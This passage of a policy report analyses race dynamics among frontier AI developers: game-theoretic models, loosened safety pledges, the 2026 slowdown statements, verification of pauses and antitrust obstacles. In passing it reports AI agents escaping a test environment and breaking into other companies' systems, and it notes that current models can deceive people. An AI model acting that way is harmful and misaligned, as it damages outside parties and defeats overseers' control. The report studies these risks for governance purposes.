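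Precautions can also help a company recruit. Amodei says that when people join Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Those companies then become more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this but worries that some candidates praise a practice only to fit in at Anthropic.

Rivals can get stuck in a dangerous pattern even when they would all prefer a safer one. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) includes a simple two-player example. Two careful players get 59 points each, while two careless ones get 68 each unless a disaster wipes out their points. If only one is careless, it gets 121.6 if it avoids disaster, and the careful player gets 5.4. At a 60 per cent risk of disaster, two careless players average about 27 points each,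 less than half the careful players' score. Yet neither would switch alone, because a player who became careful while the other stayed careless would get only 5.4. Two careful players wouldn't switch either, because one who became careless alone would average 49 instead of 59. Both patterns are stable for any risk between about 52 and 92 per cent, so which one the players end up in depends on what they expect each other to do.

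### Does being first pay?

Developers have much less reason to hurry if none of them can keep a lead. OpenAI's GPT-4 was widely considered the best language model for about a year after its release in March 2023. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in March 2024 on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers without knowing which model wrote them. OpenAI regained first place within weeks, and Google took it that August. The leader has changed repeatedly since.

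Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best models anyone can download trailed the best models of any kind by about three months on average. A year earlier, using different measures, it had put the gap at 5 to 22 months, depending on the test. A developer with a three-month lead has little time to profit from its lead before some customers can get similar quality without paying for a licence.

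Prices fall quickly too. According to Stanford's AI Index, the lowest price for a model as good as GPT-3.5, which powered the first ChatGPT, fell from $20 per million tokens (short pieces of text) in November 2022 to $0.07 within two years. Having an ability early is therefore worth much less after a year, unless the developer has used that year to win customers who stay.

Being first has so far been useful but far from decisive. ChatGPT won OpenAI customers, but Anthropic still overtook OpenAI in revenue. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes Amodei's claim that Anthropic held back its model Mythos from February to June 2026 and probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Anthropic's sales still grew very quickly in those months.

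Automated research could make a short lead matter more. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the period between an AI that automates the engineering side of machine learning and one that outdoes human scientists in every field. Research becomes ten times as fast during this period, which takes 18 months at full speed, and the second half of the progress takes only about three of those months. A developer three months behind would therefore be only halfway there when the leader finished, though the same delay would have made little difference a year earlier.

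The second developer would still finish three months later if nothing stopped it. For the lead to last, the winner would have to use those three months to do something its rivals couldn't undo, such as signing up most of the customers or buying most of the available chips. It could also keep its best models to itself so that nobody could learn from them. The record since 2023 doesn't rule out a lasting lead, because no developer has yet had a system that does AI research unaided. The case for a decisive prize therefore depends on a forecast about automated research, as it does in rivalry between states.

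### What have developers done under pressure?

Some evidence suggests that competition has made developers less careful. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving some testers only days to look for dangers in new models, compared with months previously. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that testers found some of its dangerous capabilities only after two months. OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient, so shorter tests are not necessarily worse. That month, however, the company revised its safety policy to say that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

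Anthropic made a similar change in February 2026, when it dropped its pledge to pause on its own if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Both policies let a company be less careful when a rival is close, which is how the leader behaves in the 2013 model when Δ is small. Anthropic's defence is that a lone pause "would change who the front-runner is" and little else, as it argued in an essay that summer (quoted in Felstead, 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*).

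Developers showed more restraint after July 2026, when OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into other companies' systems. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman said the incident forced OpenAI to pause model training, and that the world might have to pace AI development so that society could prepare. According to *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, and temporarily stopped work on its next model, Astra. The pause set OpenAI back, but the company had just lost control of its own agents, so it might have needed to stop even if it cared only about its business.

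In late July, employees of several frontier developers published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It says that each company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and asks the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. It doesn't ask anyone to slow down yet, which probably made it easier to sign. Fortune (2026) reported more than 1,200 signatories, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI also supported the statement as a company.

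Amodei went further on 12 September, when he called for developers to slow down. He wants companies to continue training but take enough time to make their models safe and let outsiders confirm it. He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers of stronger models from the weak ones they had. Today's models can deceive people and act on their own, so researchers could learn a lot by studying them. He believes an extra year or two of this research could greatly reduce the risk.

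Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest developers all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. This committed them to little, since none had promised to slow down by any particular amount. In *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, Huamani and Chan (2026) list competition at home and abroad, the profit motive and opposition from Trump as obstacles to a joint slowdown.

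Amodei wrote on 30 November that Anthropic had postponed the first and largest stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and safety work. Anthropic also promised not to use any new frontier model for research on improving AI capabilities until 14 days after training it. Amodei wants Congress to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to security and safety, and that more than 100 other employees would follow, but that smaller research projects continued. A few hours after Amodei's essay came out, Altman and Brockman proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become.

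Critics think Anthropic is offering to slow down very little. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, argues that developers near a precipice should stop rather than slow down slightly. He calculates that even if self-improving AI took six more generations of Claude to reach a critical level, which he calls an optimistic assumption, waiting 14 days for each generation would add only 84 days.

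Tech Trenches objects that outsiders can't verify the six-week delay because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date. However, Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its prospectus, as a risk to investors. Because a prospectus carries legal weight, Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic delayed something. Anthropic also kept releasing products, including two new models ten days before its shares began trading.

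Both objections are fair, but they apply less to Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos. Anthropic gave up part of its lead when rivals were close behind, which is when the 2013 model predicts that a leader will cut corners on safety. But the evidence of what it gave up comes from Amodei himself, and the four-month wait was much shorter than the extra year or two he wants.

### When would rivals slow down together?

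Companies might slow down without any government telling them to, because a disaster would cost them their future profits as well. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two companies that can watch each other and change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed pace, and the risk of disaster appears when AI capabilities get ahead of it. If both companies slow to the pace of safety research, they avoid the risk but their profits grow more slowly. Slowing down together is better for both of them than racing if

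h > (1 − g) × m

where h is the yearly rate of disaster if they race (averaged in a way that allows for changing risk), m is the yearly growth in profits if they race, and g is the speed of safety research as a share of full-speed development. Suppose profits would grow by 20 per cent a year in a race, and safety research moves half as fast as AI could. Slowing down then costs each company 10 percentage points of growth a year, so it is worthwhile only if racing carries a risk of about 10 per cent a year.

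Before slowing down, each company still needs a reason to think the other won't speed up. Fudenberg and Koh find that racing is the only stable outcome when risk is low, and slowing down is the only one when risk is high. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome can be stable. Faster safety research and more patience about profits both make restraint easier. The companies in the model count only their own losses, so they race at some levels of risk that everyone else would find unacceptable.

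Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder when companies can hide their newest systems for a while, because one can build a large lead before the other responds. Ignorance is safer in the 2013 model because the race happens only once, so a team can use what it learns about its rivals only to decide whether to gamble. When companies can keep responding to each other, openness lets each match the other's restraint and makes cheating less profitable. The newer model fits today's industry better, since developers release systems every few months and react to one another. But the 2013 result could matter again near the end of the race, if developers came to believe that the next system would decide the outcome.

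Gan models how much an agreement between developers might reduce the risk of catastrophe, comparing three developers that race with three that follow a common rule on how much computing power they may use to make AI more capable. The racing developers get through the dangerous period in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Those following the rule take 69 months, with a 4.1 per cent chance. The 75 per cent comes from another group's scenario, and Gan also tries 25 per cent, so these figures are illustrations of the argument rather than estimates of the real danger.

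He attributes most of the extra danger in the 75 per cent case to the contest for the prize. This partly follows from how he built the model, because he assumed that developers put half their computing power into capability research and then made the contest intense enough to explain that choice. The contest's share of the extra danger also depends on the order in which he removes the causes. It is 65 per cent on average, but 44 per cent when he starts from the lower risk.

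His finding about slowing down alone is more useful for judging Anthropic's pledges. If only one developer adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down only part of the way, and risk falls much less than under a common rule. This agrees with Anthropic's reason for giving up its pledge to pause alone, though it doesn't show that pausing alone achieves nothing.

A smaller prize would also reduce the incentive to race. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) extends the 2013 model to companies that promise to give away a large part of any extreme profits. The promise helps only if rivals believe the winner would keep it. Gan considers a more radical case where every developer immediately publishes whatever it learns about making AI more capable. Nobody could then get ahead, so developers in his model would slow to the coordinated pace. He acknowledges that real companies publish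 late and keep some research private, and that publication also helps foreign rivals.

### Checking that rivals have slowed down

Anthropic said in its summer essay that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. That would require companies in several countries to stop under the same conditions and let each other check that they had. They would also have to agree on what starts a pause, what ends it and who settles disputes.

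Amodei wants outside evaluators to work inside every frontier developer with access like an employee's, much as bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks. They could examine how a company trains its models as well as the finished product. Anthropic has started to do this, and OpenAI made the same commitment. But Mowshowitz reports that the evaluators haven't received the full access the companies promised, partly because the companies want to protect their trade secrets. He also thinks a company could easily write a risk report that met the rules but revealed very little.

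Inspectors can sometimes deter cheating without catching every case. *To regulate or not* (2019) models a race with many rounds, in which developers share a market in proportion to their speed and lose their income for a round if someone catches them ignoring safety. Suppose a careless developer works 1.5 times as fast as its one careful rival, and precautions slow developers down but add no other expense. The careless developer gets 60 per cent of the market instead of 50, so a one-in-six chance of getting caught is enough to cancel the gain (five-sixths of 60 is 50). The chance would have to be much higher for a developer that expected to win everything by cheating once, which is another way that belief in a decisive prize makes restraint harder.

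CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December, officials and the six companies that signed the White House accord in September agreed on deadlines for its checks. Each company is to hire an external auditor and form an internal monitoring team by the end of the year, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. These measures could make a race less dangerous, but the accord doesn't limit how fast anyone develops AI, so Gan expects the race to continue at the same speed. In his model, even making every developer devote a quarter of its computing power to safety only lowers the risk from 75 to about 54 per cent.

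### Would an agreement be legal?

American competition law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors, but usually condemn agreements to limit output without considering their benefits. Felstead warns that a joint pause could look like an agreement to limit output, because the companies would be agreeing not to develop or sell something. The features that would make a pause work, such as inspections and penalties for cheating, would also help prove that an agreement existed.

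Felstead assesses several versions of a plan by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities.

| Arrangement | What could keep rivals to it | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Each company decides for itself whether to pause | Public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Each company signs a contract with the same auditor, who can trigger pauses | Separate contracts that have much the same effect as a joint agreement | Uncertain, but easier to defend |
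| The companies sign an agreement with each other | A binding commitment | High |

A company accused of breaking antitrust law might not be able to use safety as a defence. When a society of American engineers argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous work, the Supreme Court rejected the argument as an attack on the law's basic policy. Felstead thinks courts might treat catastrophic risks from AI differently. But a company's lawyers would still worry about years of litigation and damages of three times the harm.

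In September, Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver to allow certain conversations about safety. By October, AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and permission to cooperate, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. He thinks they are trying to protect themselves from new competitors. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller developer Cohere, objects to a small group of companies writing the rules for everyone under a waiver. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

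Other sceptics say companies don't need an exemption. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said his company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for weeks and saw no need for a waiver to talk about it. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that Jonathan Kanter, who used to run the Justice Department's antitrust division, also thinks legitimate cooperation on safety is lawful. The division's current head has offered to meet any frontier developer that has a concern.

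Lehane and Felstead may both be right, because sharing information about a danger is different from agreeing to delay products. A 2014 government statement reassures companies that they can exchange technical details of cyberattacks, but it doesn't clearly cover an agreement on how fast to develop AI or when to release it. Existing law therefore probably allows developers to warn each other about a dangerous behaviour, but they would take a serious legal risk by promising each other to stop training.

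Felstead thinks the cleanest solution would be a law requiring all frontier developers to stop at specified levels of danger. The companies would be obeying the law rather than conspiring, and a developer that refused to sign an agreement would have to stop too. Such a law would also partly answer Gomez, since Congress would write the rules, though large companies could still lobby for ones that smaller rivals would struggle to meet. Felstead doubted in June that Congress would act soon, and an American law could not by itself slow a developer in China.
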